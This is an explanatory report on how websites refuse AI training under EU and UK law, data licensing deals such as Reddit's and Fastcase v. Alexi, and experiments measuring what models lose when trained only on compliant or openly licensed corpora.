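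Szpunar's reading of the opt-out favours publishers more than the Hamburg appeal ruling did. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to refuse and specifically mentions Google-Extended. A reservation in a site's terms may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This would give the newspaper in the example a reasonable case over copies made today, though it would have to prove what crawlers can do. Szpunar also limits the exception to lawful access, which rules out copying from obvious pirate sites or by getting round technical protection.

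The rest of the opinion concerns Gemini's answers. Szpunar distinguishes the facts in an article, which anyone may repeat, from the way the article expresses them. A chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question may infringe the publisher's right if it got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer follows the wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles have implicitly agreed to this use.

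The example Like Company gave will probably fail this test, because Gemini's summary was mostly invented and so hardly reproduces the original. The company's article reported that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and public criticism, neither of which was in the article.

The opinion does not bind the Court, but the judges often follow Advocates General. The Court has yet to set a date for its judgment. If it follows this opinion, it may decline to answer the training questions, and publishers would have no binding EU ruling on what counts as a valid refusal.

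The exception also may not cover what a model retains after training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the mining exception did not apply to this. If higher courts agree, a rightholder who never opted out could still have a claim when a model can reproduce their work.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

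Courts enforce Article 4 through individual lawsuits, but the EU's AI Act also makes respecting opt-outs a regulatory duty. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under this policy, they must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect Article 4 opt-outs. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

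The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which appeared in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to:

- use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it;
- respect other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are state of the art and widely used by rightholders;
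- leave paywalls and other effective technical barriers in place, and keep their crawlers off sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers;
- give rightholders a contact for complaints.

Companies that also run a search engine are encouraged, but do not commit, to make sure that refusing AI training does not harm a site's place in search results. This is the problem that matters most to sites dealing with Google.

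OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign still has the duty under Article 53 and must show in some other way that it complies.

A signatory can keep its commitments under the code and still infringe copyright. Plain-language terms are not a protocol, so a signatory could copy articles from a newspaper whose robots.txt file allows crawling, even if the newspaper's terms ban the copying. But the code does not limit how rightholders may reserve their rights under the directive, so a court could still find the ban valid.

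The IETF's work on signals has been slow, but if it adopts its "train-ai" label as a standard, the code will also require signatories to respect it. Until then, a rightholder who uses the label has to argue that it is state of the art and widely used.

In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to draw up a list of opt-out protocols that providers should have to follow. The choice was still contested on 2 September 2026, when Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, urged the Commission not to mandate flawed mechanisms and to support international standards instead. Wham was writing on a blog run by a technology trade association, whose members would have to build support for every protocol on the list.

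Groups with different interests also want clearer rules. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study that Meta paid for, supports the opt-out but argues that it needs standard, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when they are valid. In October 2026 Creative Commons told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed standard, and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. It also complained that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected, though the large American developers' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' test.

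A registry could help authors who have no control over a website. The person who wrote the washing-machine post could register a refusal that covered copies on other sites, which robots.txt cannot do. Developers would have to recognise the post wherever it appeared, which is harder for a few paragraphs that people have edited and reposted than for a photograph or a book.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce Article 53. It can demand documents and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is a short time to investigate a company and hear its defence, and the debate since August has mostly been about which signals providers must respect. Under the act's recitals, the Commission's AI Office is supposed to check that a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but not to examine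 the data work by work, so a newspaper that wants to know whether a company took a particular article will need to sue.

### Proof, place and time

A rightholder who sues over training usually cannot see the training data. Szpunar found no evidence that Like Company's articles had been used, although the company had an example of Gemini discussing one of them. A chatbot can describe a page it has just fetched, so such an answer proves little about training. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar points to the public summaries as a way to check whether developers respect refusals.

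The summaries will help large sites most. The Commission's template asks a provider to list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, and small companies may list fewer. A forum with 30 million pages would probably appear, but a repair blog with 200 might not. If a developer got the forum's posts from Common Crawl, the summary might name only Common Crawl. Some rightholders want a presumption of use, under which the developer would have to prove that it had not trained on a work. Biga regards this as a major barrier to AI development. It would burden developers with poor records, but only the developer can check whether it used a work.

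The opt-out is harder to enforce when training happens outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so if a US company copies a Dutch forum's pages onto servers in Virginia and trains there, Dutch copyright law does not apply to those copies. The company could defend the copying as fair use in a US court. The AI Act tries to close this gap by applying its copyright duty to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

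The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that this reach is disputed, and Quintais's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) examines whether it extends EU law improperly. Even if this reach is valid, the Commission enforces the duty and would collect any fine. The Dutch forum could complain but would get no damages under the act.

Many copies are also made before the rightholder refuses. A developer that copied a site before the site objected could rely on Article 4 at the time, and may keep the copies for as long as mining requires. The directive does not specify whether the developer may still train its next model on them after a refusal. A new training run usually involves making new copies, and the Hamburg appeal judges assessed the agency's refusal as of the time of the disputed use. By that reasoning, a court could hold that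 copies made after a refusal need the rightholder's permission.

Few sites have opted out in any form. Law firm REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* argues that this creates a presumption that training is lawful, since most content carries no reservation in the required format. Lawenda's low opt-out rates support the claim that most content carries no such reservation. Shoptet's default may also have changed the legal position of thousands of Czech shops, since each new robots.txt line may count as a reservation under Article 4.

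UK law is formally stricter than EU law. Since 2014 the UK has allowed text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that copies articles in the UK to train a commercial model needs a licence even if the publisher has not objected. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an EU-style opt-out, but after strong opposition from musicians, authors and publishers it said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. The stricter rule has done little for rightholders when training happens abroad. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its training claim against Stability AI in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the company had trained its image generator in the UK. The High Court then held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures.

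## Paid access and data licences

A site can charge AI developers more for access when free access is much worse than paid access, so sellers close interfaces, block crawlers and sue. Buyers get complete, current data and protection from legal claims that might or might not succeed.

Many sites began to want payment because crawlers were sending few readers back. Cloudflare measures this with a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor it sends to a site. Chowdhury reports a ratio of about five for Google. Anthropic's was about 70,900 in one week of June 2025 and under 2,000 by July 2026. The ratio can overstate the imbalance because visits that start in an app often carry no record of their origin, but this probably doesn't explain a gap of several hundredfold between the two companies.

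### Reddit's path to licences

Until 2023, anyone could collect Reddit posts in bulk through its API without paying. That April, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the *New York Times* that Reddit did not need to give the value of its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. In July, Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, who developed the Apollo app, calculated that its 7 billion requests a month would cost about $20 million a year, and he shut the app down.

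Reddit's API price of about $0.24 per 1,000 requests hurt apps far more than it would have hurt an AI developer. One request can return up to 100 posts, so a billion posts would cost about $2,400. But the API's terms did not permit training AI models on the posts, and Reddit later sold that permission separately.

Reddit announced a licence with Google on 22 February 2024, the day it filed to go public. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) puts the licence's value at $60 million a year. In the filing, Reddit valued the data licences it had signed that January at $203 million over two to three years. The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google* includes OpenAI's licence in that total, but Reddit announced the OpenAI deal three months after the filing. The companies have not disclosed the price of the OpenAI deal. Mythos' *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals* gives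 a press estimate of roughly $70 million a year.

Reddit's long-term contracts, mostly content licences, would bring in $118.9 million in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027, according to the note *3. Revenue* (2026) in its annual filing for 2025. The two press figures add up to a higher total, $130 million a year, so one of them may be too high, or a contract may end during 2026. The steep drop for 2027 suggests that most of the current licences expire by early that year.

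Reddit also restricted free access in July 2024 by changing its robots.txt file to refuse crawlers in general. The news site 404 Media found that Google was the only major search engine still showing new Reddit posts. Reddit denied that the Google deal was the reason, saying that some other search engines would not make enforceable promises about using Reddit content for AI.

Reddit's data licences bring in much less than its advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports that ads supplied $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The other $48 million came from a category that PPC Land describes as mainly data licensing. Reddit therefore has more revenue at risk if AI answers keep readers away than it earns by licensing its data. It told shareholders in October that visits from search had fallen "meaningfully"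 and that its 130 million daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage.

This has changed what Reddit wants from Google. In September 2025 Reddit was proposing a partnership that would encourage Google's users to contribute to its forums, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). By July 2026 the press was reporting that Reddit might end the licence. EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* presents this as a choice between deal revenue and audience. Reddit has not announced a renewal.

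Reddit now plans to become mainly a logged-in service, though visitors without an account will still see the homepage, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only*, reports that tests were to begin in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping. Scrapers would lose most of their free access, which should raise the price of a licence. Reddit can afford this better than most forums, because logged-in and app users bring in more than 80 percent of what it earns from its audience.

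### Two other sellers

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles. In May 2025 it licensed its journalism to Amazon for training and for use in products such as the Alexa assistant. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year.

Stack Overflow began selling API access to Google and OpenAI in 2024, for undisclosed sums, although anyone may reuse its posts under a Creative Commons licence. The buyers were paying partly for convenience, since a structured feed saves them from crawling the site and working out which answers are current. They may also have wanted to avoid disputes over whether a chatbot gives the credit the licence requires.

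### What a licence contains

Reddit has not published its licensing agreements. In its lawsuits, it describes the security and deletion duties they contain, and Google said that its licence would let it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content.

A well-drafted licence names each permitted use separately. Proskauer advises listing pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval (where a model looks up documents to answer a question), as well as rights over model weights and outputs. It also suggests distinguishing generative models from those that only detect patterns, and stating whether the licence covers technologies invented later.

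Audit clauses typically let the seller, or an outside auditor, inspect the buyer's records. Useful records would list who had access to the data and which files went into each training run. Chowdhury's terms.txt would add a tamper-evident log of signed receipts for every page delivered. The log could show that a buyer took pages its licence didn't cover, but not what the buyer did with them.

### How far the deletion duty reaches

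A deletion duty still applies after the buyer has received the data, unlike a site's own controls. Reddit notifies its licensees of deletions. It also requires developers who use its public API to remove deleted posts, and recommends that they clear stored content within 48 hours.

Suppose the forum with the washing-machine post has a similar licence with an AI developer. The developer trains a model in January, and the author deletes the post in March.

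| Copy | Does the deletion reach it? |
|---|---|
| The post in the developer's stored feed | Yes, using the post's identifier |
| The index a chatbot searches to answer questions | Yes, once the developer updates the index |
| Cleaned files for the next training run | Only if the developer recorded where each passage came from |
| Questions and answers that a model wrote from the post | Only with the same records, and if the contract covers rewritten text |
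| The model trained in January | No, unless the developer retrains it |
| Copies in Common Crawl or on other sites | No, because their holders did not sign the licence |

The duty can therefore keep the post out of the next model while the January model stays in use, perhaps for a year or more. Because the only sure way to remove a post's influence is to retrain, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make retraining cheaper in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into *S* parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. It then retrains only the models whose parts contained a deleted item. If *k* deletions fall at random, the expected number of models to retrain is:

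S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

If the training data is split into 20 parts and a separate model is trained on each, one deletion requires retraining one model, or 5 percent of the work. Ten deletions affect about 8 of the 20 models, and a hundred affect nearly all of them. A large forum might see a hundred deletions in an hour. Splitting the data also makes each model weaker, which is a serious drawback for language models because they improve with more text.

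Adjusting an existing model so that it stops producing the material takes less computation than retraining it, but researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten text with a little further training. Most posts have little remaining influence, since a model rarely memorises a few paragraphs that appeared once in its training data. The influence matters more when a post contained someone's name or address and other sites had copied it.

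### Fastcase v. Alexi

A seller can also ask a court to order the destruction of a model trained outside the licence. Fastcase, a US legal research company, is suing Alexi, a Toronto company that sells AI legal research, and wants it to destroy both the trained data and the model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*.

In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Fastcase agreed to supply Alexi with US court opinions and daily updates. Court opinions are in the public domain, so Fastcase relies mainly on the contract to control how the data is used. Alexi could use the data for "internal research purposes", but not for commercial purposes or to compete with Fastcase. Alexi needed Fastcase's consent to publish, copy or distribute any of it.

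At first, Alexi's software found relevant passages and lawyers reviewed the memos it sold to customers. It later launched a chat-based platform where customers ask questions directly and can open the full text of cases. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the data to train and run this service. LawSites (2026) summarises the arguments in both sides' heavily redacted briefs. Fastcase argues that customer-driven research is not internal. Alexi replies that only its own software queries the data, that the contract does not require a human researcher, and that Fastcase always knew Alexi sold AI-generated memos.

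Alexi has the better argument on "commercial purposes". If the phrase covered any paid product, Alexi would have broken the contract with its first memo, and the licence would have been useless to it. Fastcase's stronger point is that showing customers whole cases looks like distribution, though Alexi says a Fastcase executive permitted this.

The parties also disagree about why Fastcase enforced the contract. Clio, a legal software company, bought Fastcase's parent, vLex, for about $1 billion in November 2025. Under Alexi's licence, any company that acquired Alexi could buy Fastcase's whole archive of cases without restrictions. Alexi says Clio saw this option as a threat to what it was buying and used the alleged breach as a pretext. Fastcase answers that its motives are irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract.

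Fastcase stopped the daily updates on 3 December 2025. Judge Richard Leon refused to restore them that month because Alexi's harm was mainly economic and too speculative, according to LawSites (2025). In June 2026 both sides asked him to decide the contract claims without a trial. He scheduled a hearing for 8 July, the latest reported stage of the case. LawSites expected the hearing to cover issues including internal research, the display of cases and whether Fastcase gave proper notice. Leon could decide the contract claim on one of those issues without settling whether the licence covered training.

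Another dispute over Clio's data shows how much a seller's power depends on updates, since a seller can withhold new data much more easily than it can take back old data. In 2017 ROSS Intelligence, the startup that Thomson Reuters later sued over training, paid $900,000 for a database of cases and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for new ones. ROSS closed in 2021 and now wants the updates to resume, but Clio, which owns the data, sued in October 2026 for a ruling that it does not have to supply them. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, notes that Clio does not challenge whatever rights ROSS has in the older cases.

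### Charging per crawl

Negotiating a contract costs too much for most sites, so Cloudflare has tried to automate the sale of access. Its Pay Per Crawl system, in private beta since July 2025, lets a site allow, block or charge each crawler that Cloudflare can identify. When a site charges a crawler, the crawler first receives a "402 Payment Required" response with the price. If it agrees to pay, it gets the page, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

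Per-request fees bring in little money unless a site is very large. At Chowdhury's example price of $0.002 a request, a forum with 30 million pages would earn $60,000 from one complete copy, then $40 a day if it added 20,000 pages daily. A repair blog with 200 pages would earn 40 cents from one complete copy. Reddit would need 30 billion paid requests a year to match Google's reported fee.

Charging per request also works poorly for training, because a developer can pay once and reuse its copy for every later model. In July 2026 Cloudflare said that the number of fetches was a poor guide to value and began changing the system to Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer. This solves the problem for AI search but leaves training without a price, because a training run produces no answer for a page to appear in. Cloudflare has named Ceramic.ai and You.com as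 partners in the experiment, but none of the leading model developers.

There is little public evidence of payments. Cloudflare has announced prices and partners, but there are no published totals for what sites have received. Scrapers that disguise their identity avoid payment under either system.

### Collective licensing

The coalition behind Really Simple Licensing set up a collective in 2025 to negotiate with AI companies for many sites at once. It is modeled on music collecting societies, which license many songwriters' work to radio stations for one fee and divide the money among the songwriters. Publishers and platforms backed it at launch, but no AI developers did.

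In 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center, a US licensing body, added AI rights to the licences that companies buy for their employees. Those rights cover only AI use inside the company, so a developer cannot rely on them to train a public chatbot. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books is the largest known payout to a big group of rightholders over AI, but it gave Anthropic no licence for future books.

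A collective would cut the cost of negotiating, but most sites' shares would be small. If developers paid $1 billion a year and the collective divided it equally among the 41.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's November archive, each would get about $24. If it divided the money by amount of text, most would go to the largest sites. A collective also needs rights it can withhold from developers. US developers have little reason to pay for training rights if courts keep finding that training is fair use, but in the EU a valid opt-out gives a collective a right it can license.

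### Who gains

The sellers that do well have large, frequently updated collections and a way to keep scrapers out. Their buyers are mostly companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars a year on one source. A startup that obeys sites' refusals can't match that, and money is not always enough to get a licence. Alexi alleges in its counterclaims, reported by LawSites (2026), that Westlaw does not license its database to outside AI companies and that LexisNexis licenses its own only to Harvey. Alexi has an interest in making the market look closed, but if the allegation is accurate, Clio's purchase of Fastcase left a new legal AI company with very few places to buy case law in bulk.

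Users have had little say in how their posts are licensed. Reddit users can't opt out of its deals and still post publicly. In March 2024 Reddit disclosed that the US Federal Trade Commission was inquiring into its sale of user content for AI training. When Stack Overflow announced its OpenAI deal that May, some users deleted or altered their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the users, so a requirement like Reddit's that licensees remove deleted posts would not have helped them.

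If Reddit had shared its entire non-advertising revenue from the third quarter of 2026 equally among its 130.3 million daily users, each would have received 37 cents. People who write a great deal could fairly claim more, and Reddit has the records to identify them. Asking permission is also possible when there are fewer authors. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on selected titles for three years, and each author could refuse.

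## How refused data still reaches developers, and what refusal costs them

A developer that has no licence for a site and does not crawl it can still end up training on the site's text, because copies reach developers by other routes. The site's own controls cover few of these routes.

### Routes around a refusal

The main way refused data still reaches developers is probably through copies that crawlers made before the site refused. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from the more popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of educational text drawn from Common Crawl, and checked each address against its site's current robots.txt file. In their sample, over 20 percent of the text that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to its crawler by August 2025. The crawler had followed the rules in force when it visited.

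Developers can also get a site's text from Common Crawl when the site has blocked their own crawlers. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, corpora built from Common Crawl made up more than 80 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. In September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most visited sites barred OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and 9.5 percent barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so at least 1 percent refused OpenAI's crawler but left their text available through Common Crawl. Sites can keep new posts out of Common Crawl by requiring a login to read them.

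People also republish text from sites that refuse AI crawlers on sites that don't. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site refused AI crawlers, then searched the rest for 50-word passages that also appear in *New York Times* articles. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent. One remaining match was a blog's repost of a *Times* report on a quantum-computing laboratory involving Google and NASA. Some matches are not leaks. For example, part of the overlap with Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, was Poe's "The Raven", which a user had quoted.

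Scrapers can copy a site's text from a search engine instead of the site. Reddit accuses SerpApi of taking its posts from Google's results, and Perplexity of using them in its answers. Results pages show excerpts, so this method is more useful to a chatbot that needs a few sentences on a topic than to a developer building a corpus.

Data resellers such as Bright Data, which both X and Meta sued, scrape websites for their customers, so a developer can buy a site's data without ever visiting the site. Developers seldom disclose these purchases, so outsiders cannot tell how much training data comes from resellers.

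Users also bring pages into chats, as when ChatGPT opened a barred page for Cui and colleagues. In September 2025, only 6.5 percent of the million most visited sites barred ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches pages for users, so at least 4 percent barred GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. Nobody has shown how much of the text in these chats is later used to train a model.

| Route | Does a new robots.txt rule reach it? | What else might |
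|---|---|---|
| Copies made earlier | No | A developer that filters its old data again, a licence with a deletion duty, or an EU opt-out if the developer makes new copies |
| Common Crawl | Only future crawls, and only if the rule covers CCBot | A login, or Common Crawl's opt-out registry if corpus builders use it |
| Mirrors and quotations | No | A copyright claim by the author or publisher, except where the law allows the quotation |
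| Scraped search results | Only if the site leaves the search engine | The search engine's anti-bot system, and possibly Section 1201 |
| Data resellers | No | Server blocks, a login, or a contract claim against a reseller that accepted the terms |
| Pages in chats | Only if the company's fetcher obeys it | A login, though a member can still paste the text |

### A test with the refused pages left out

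These routes matter less if the refused text adds little to a model. Fan and colleagues, who work at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, tested this by training small models with and without it. They treated a site as refusing if its robots.txt file in January 2025 barred any of the AI crawlers on their list, which covered eleven organisations, or barred all crawlers. Leaving those sites out removed 8 percent of the text in FineWeb-Edu. They call the effect on a model's scores the data compliance gap:

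gap = score with all pages − score without refused pages

Researchers trained two otherwise identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full corpus and one from a compliant corpus that left out refused data. Across ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the full-corpus model averaged 42.5 percent and the compliant model 42.8 percent. Both scored 32.0 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. A third model, trained without text from another 1,158 news publishers (about 4 percent more of the text), averaged 42.6 percent across the ten tests.

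The averages include CommonsenseQA, on which the two models scored 20.8 and 20.2 percent. Guessing among its five answers would score 20, so the test cannot be used to compare them. The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a two-choice test, and without it the other model leads by 0.3 points. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures what a developer loses from less varied data but does not measure the effect of having less of it.

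On a harder benchmark of factual questions, however, Fan and colleagues found that the compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead.

To compare subjects, the researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more. In some runs they added back refused pages from one subject, much as a developer might if it bought a licence late in training.

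| Subject put back | Test | Compliant only | With refused pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 | −0.5 |
| News | Facts that changed over time | 52.8 | 54.1 | +1.3 |
| Medicine | Questions from biomedical papers | 61.4 | 63.0 | +1.6 |
| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 | +2.4 |
| Maths and science | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

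Fan and colleagues regard medicine as the only subject with a consistent gap. The two gains from adding medical pages are larger than the changes unrelated pages produced on the same tests. But in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding the medical pages lowered the score on biomedical papers by 0.4 points.

The medical and news pages were also a very small share of the training text. The researchers mixed about 10 billion tokens of medical pages and about 1 billion of news pages into a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens, in their natural proportions. The last 100 billion tokens would then have included roughly 220 million from medical sites and 22 million from news sites. With so little news, the lack of a clear effect is only weak evidence that news doesn't matter.

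Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9 percent correctly, and the compliant model answered 27.5 percent. That difference is 14 questions, which could easily be due to chance, and guessing would score 25 percent, so the result is weak evidence for their conclusion that compliance makes a model lose specific knowledge from the newspaper. GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 89.8 percent correctly without being shown the articles. A model that size might lose far more by complying, or it might learn the same facts elsewhere.

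### Apertus

Apertus shows what the same filter does in a full-sized project. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they applied refusals to old data:

1. They ranked domains by how much text they contributed to two corpora built from Common Crawl, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
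2. They collected each domain's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. They deleted everything that the file barred to AI crawlers, from data going back to 2013.
4. They treated a site with no available file as having given permission.

The filter removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the non-English ones. It is much stricter than the usual practice of respecting only the rules in force on the day of the crawl. But it doesn't cover smaller domains, or a forum that bans training only in its terms of service.

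The developers also used a training method called Goldfish loss, which skips some of the tokens a model would normally learn to predict. They skipped about 2 percent. To test the method, they added passages from public-domain books to the training data, some of them 128 times, and report that it prevented the model from reciting them. The method could limit verbatim copying of a *Times* article that reached the corpus through a blog.

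Apertus matched similar models on tests of general language understanding but fell well behind on factual knowledge. These are scores for the base models, before any training as chatbots:

| Model | Release | Language understanding, six tests | MMLU | Regional knowledge, 44 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 67.8 | 80.7 | 67.7 |
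| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute) | March 2025 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | July 2024 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 |

The deficit can't all be attributed to the refusals. The smaller Apertus scored 61.6 on MMLU, close to the 63.4 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving to the large version added 12.5 points for Llama but only 3.6 for Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say their tight schedule left no time to work out how the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, should change with size. That could explain much of the shortfall. Alternatively, large models may make better use of the rarer material that refusals remove, which experiments on models of 1.5 billion parameters cannot rule out. About 40 percent of Apertus's training data was also in languages other than English, so it had less English text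 than its total of 15 trillion tokens suggests.

The developers have since improved the model. They released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre that hosts it for Swiss academics. Its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, reports 4 trillion tokens of further training for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, and performance comparable to that of similarly sized models. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, saying that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

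### Training only on openly licensed text

Apertus keeps any page whose site has not refused. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that includes only text whose owner has given permission or that copyright does not protect. The corpus holds 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, computer code and transcripts of YouTube videos. It excludes text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

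Checking the permissions took a lot of work. People often repost copyrighted text online under licences they have no right to grant, which the researchers call licence laundering. To avoid it, they left out several existing collections with unreliable licence labels. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers and checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a licence on a page may cover only one photograph.

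They trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Comma on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama 7B, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on exam questions and code and weaker on everyday common sense. A version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 7B. These comparisons are a fair test of the data, but the other models are older, from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, released just over a month before Comma and trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

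Kandpal and colleagues could not simply train Comma for longer, because there was not enough suitable text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and repetition brings diminishing returns. Suitable text is even scarcer outside English. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 1 percent of what Apertus trained on.

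The kind of text also matters. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of data from several corpora, and the model trained on their own corpus scored much lower than the one trained on FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue. They cite research suggesting that personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies improve scores on this test. Their corpus mostly lacks such text, including posts like the one about a washing-machine bearing.

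Later tests confirm the disadvantage but suggest that it depends more on the mix of text than on the licences. In *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), two openly licensed datasets, including Comma's, trailed every carefully filtered dataset of mixed or unspecified licensing at every model size. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which adds synthetic text to permissively licensed sources, was the exception. A model trained on it roughly matched one trained on FineWeb-Edu, mostly because it did better on two tests where training on instruction-like text helps. On the other nine tests, the FineWeb-Edu model led by 0.64 to 0.59.

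Synthetic text may come from a model that trained on pages whose owners refused permission. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text for this reason.

Openly licensed data can also reach developers through copies held elsewhere, even when the original site refuses crawlers. Stack Exchange is among the 50 largest sources that Fan and colleagues removed for refusing crawlers, but its users' posts carry a Creative Commons licence, and the Common Pile includes them from copies at the Internet Archive. BioMed Central, which publishes open-access medical journals, is on the same list, although its papers generally carry licences that allow reuse. A developer that wants to close the medical gap could get many of these papers from public repositories if it is willing to treat the licence as overriding robots.txt.

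### What compliant corpora lose

Refusals could change the kind of sources a model learns from without changing its average test scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for such a change in sources among 3,668 news outlets that the site Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political slant and accuracy.

| Outlets | Share that bar GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
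| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Training data has shifted in the same direction. From the first FineWeb release of 2020 to the first of 2025, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. Using a separate measure, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from "hyperpartisan" sites rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. In their discussion they give much larger increases, 54.6 percent for the left and 43.5 percent for the right, but their reported results do not support these figures.

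They do not claim that refusals caused the shift. Their comparison starts three years before sites began barring GPTBot, and the web changed over those years.

"Hyperpartisan" is also a broad label here, because it applies to any site whose sharers on Twitter were mostly registered with one US party. Word pairs that stood out in the left-leaning text included "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency, while those in the right-leaning text included "Jesus" with "God". Much of this text may therefore come from universities and churches, and training on more of it would not necessarily make a model more extreme.

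Other measurements suggest smaller changes. Fan and colleagues sorted FineWeb-Edu by topic and format before and after filtering and found that the overall distribution barely changed, though the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell somewhat and the share of personal blogs rose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the proportion of FineWeb good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. Reliable and unreliable outlets may also differ less in how often they block crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest, since about a quarter of each group in the earlier test of news sites appeared to block ClaudeBot at the server.

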